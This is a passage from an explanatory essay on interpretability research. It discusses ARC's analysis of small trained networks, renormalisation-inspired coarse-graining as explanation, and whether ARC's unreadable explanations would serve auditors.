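The next model that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found approximate roles for five of the neurons. One holds the largest number before the most recent one, and another holds the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. These five have only a few strong connections. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and their roles remain unclear.

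This is the best small-scale evidence for the pessimistic view, since the analysis succeeded where the weights were sparse and stalled where they were dense. But a failed attempt doesn't show that no explanation exists. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses the same idea and is right 99% of the time, so the trained network may compress the same calculation into 16 neurons.

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder and executive director, separates two claims in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, arguing that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have found. This record gives the claim some support, but people may have studied mostly phenomena that looked explicable. The second claim is that explaining a trained network is not much harder than finding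 it by training, and he puts the chance of this below 50%. The second claim matters more in practice, because an explanation that nobody can find is of little use to an auditor.

### Explanation by discarding detail

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing renormalisation from physics. This method repeatedly replaces a detailed description with a coarser one and tracks which quantities still matter. Quantities that grow in importance are called relevant, and those that lose importance are called irrelevant.

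For example, suppose each of 1,024 coordinates contains the same signal of 0.1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the coordinates in groups of four leaves the signal at 0.1 but halves the noise. After five rounds, one coordinate remains, with a signal of 0.1 and noise of about 0.03. The signal was relevant and the noise irrelevant, although the noise was ten times as large in every original coordinate. An SAE threshold would probably have missed this signal.

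Such a method could explain a dense component by showing that most of its details don't affect the result. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended explanations of this kind in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They argued that a simple model can explain why many different fluids flow alike if we can show that the differences between their molecules don't matter.

Averaging worked in the example because we knew which coordinates to combine and that the signal had the same sign in all of them. We often have this information for physical systems, because nearby particles interact most strongly. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of distance. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of text over which a variable changes and the variance along different directions, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't show which of these works.

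They also want guarantees about how much the details left out of the coarse description can affect the output. This may be the hardest part, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect. For instance, an adversary could use the parts that seem unimportant under VPD to ruin a model's predictions. We can safely ignore fine detail only if it stays unimportant on the inputs we care about.

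### Do these methods explain or only predict?

Williams and colleagues distinguish a mechanistic model, which captures the causes of a behaviour, from a descriptive one, which captures only its regularities. A mechanistic model should also let us predict what would happen if we changed the system. Cumulant propagation does this to some extent. If we change a weight, we can use the method to calculate how the average output changes, whereas a curve fitted to past outputs would need refitting.

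Running a network shows the effect of changing a weight, but we wouldn't call that an explanation. To explain the network's behavior, an estimate of its output has to do more, such as identify which facts about the weights produce that output. Cumulant propagation does this when a few low-order statistics are enough to account for it. We accept a similar explanation of gas pressure, which depends on the average motion of the molecules and not on the path of each one.

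The explanations ARC has in mind for trained networks may be much less readable. *Competing with sampling* allows them to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use them to answer questions about the model's behaviour. ARC describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, so whether ARC's approach counts as explanation depends partly on the definition used.

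Whether an unreadable explanation is enough depends on the question. It could give a developer a reliable estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe. But an auditor may want to know why the model gave one particular answer, and an average over inputs doesn't identify the cause of a single output. ARC hopes eventually to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons on a particular input, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet formulated this goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.
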